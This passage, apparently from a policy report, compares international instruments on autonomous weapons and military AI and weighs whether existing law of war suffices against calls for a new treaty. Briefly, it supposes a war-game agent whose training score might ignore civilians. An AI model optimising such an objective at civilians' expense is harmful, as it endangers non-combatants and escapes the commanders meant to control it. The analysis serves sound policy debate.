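| General Assembly draft on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapons | None, a call to negotiate | Nothing specific |
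| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | Weapons and decision support | None, though it points to existing law | Covers the whole life cycle in principle |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Weapons and decision support | None, a political commitment | Testing and auditable methods, nothing on rewards |
| REAIM texts, 2023–2026 | Weapons and decision support | None, political commitments | Testing and staff training, nothing on rewards |
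| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None, a joint political statement | Nothing |
| US–China channel, 2026 | AI incidents and dialogue | None, an arrangement to talk | Nothing specific |

None of these instruments limits what a designer may reward in a war game. The Political Declaration comes closest because it deals with a system's defined uses. Planning an attack on a real town is a different use from winning simulated battles, so if an agent had learned only the latter, a reviewer could ask whether its score counted civilians. But no government has to answer, and the declaration has no inspectors.

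Acheson reports that the January draft of the Geneva text let states develop and acquire otherwise prohibited weapons for "training and the development of countermeasures". Here "training" means training troops, not AI. The chair had taken the idea from the cluster munitions treaty, which lets states keep some munitions so that people can learn to clear them. The critics' objection to this exception still has some force for software, because anyone with a copy of a prohibited targeting program could load it onto thousands of drones, whereas a cluster bomb kept for bomb-disposal lessons stays in storage.

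### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient. The laws of war already require every attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. In its paper for the Review Conference, the United States added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. It prefers a non-binding document because governments can apply one without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes.

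The last point is a good one, because a treaty written in 2018 would probably not have anticipated swarms or language models, and amending a treaty by consensus is slow. Existing law also has the advantage of binding states that would refuse to join a new protocol.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties leave too much undecided. The law requires a commander to take feasible precautions but doesn't specify whether a drone may search for targets for ten minutes or ten hours. They also see a gap in accountability. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, explained in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) that the law places obligations on states and people, not machines. If a drone bombs a bus because of an error that its commander could not have foreseen, the state may owe compensation, but a court would struggle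 to convict the commander of a war crime, which normally requires intent or knowledge. A rule against launching a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict would make the launch itself an offence.

This is the strongest argument for new law, and it applies even if all sides accept the existing rules. But a breach could be as hard to prove under a treaty as it is now, because investigators often cannot tell from the outside whether a drone chose its own target. Specific limits on area and duration might be somewhat easier to check, because a wreck found 80 km outside a declared zone is evidence that does not depend on the drone's software.

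Treaty supporters often cite the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had used the weapons in war. This precedent is encouraging, but armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas jamming gives them a strong reason to want drones that need no pilot. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because they fear Russia, which suggests that states may leave a treaty when they come to want the weapon it forbids.

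A majority could try to go ahead without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it if 65 of the 128 parties agree. States could also write a separate treaty, as they did for cluster munitions. In den Bosch considers such a breakaway risky because the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. Japan's government similarly told the UN in 2024 that rules need consensus to be effective and that all the relevant states should take part. 日本時事新聞 adds in its own commentary that a protocol which Japan's neighbours refused to join would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.
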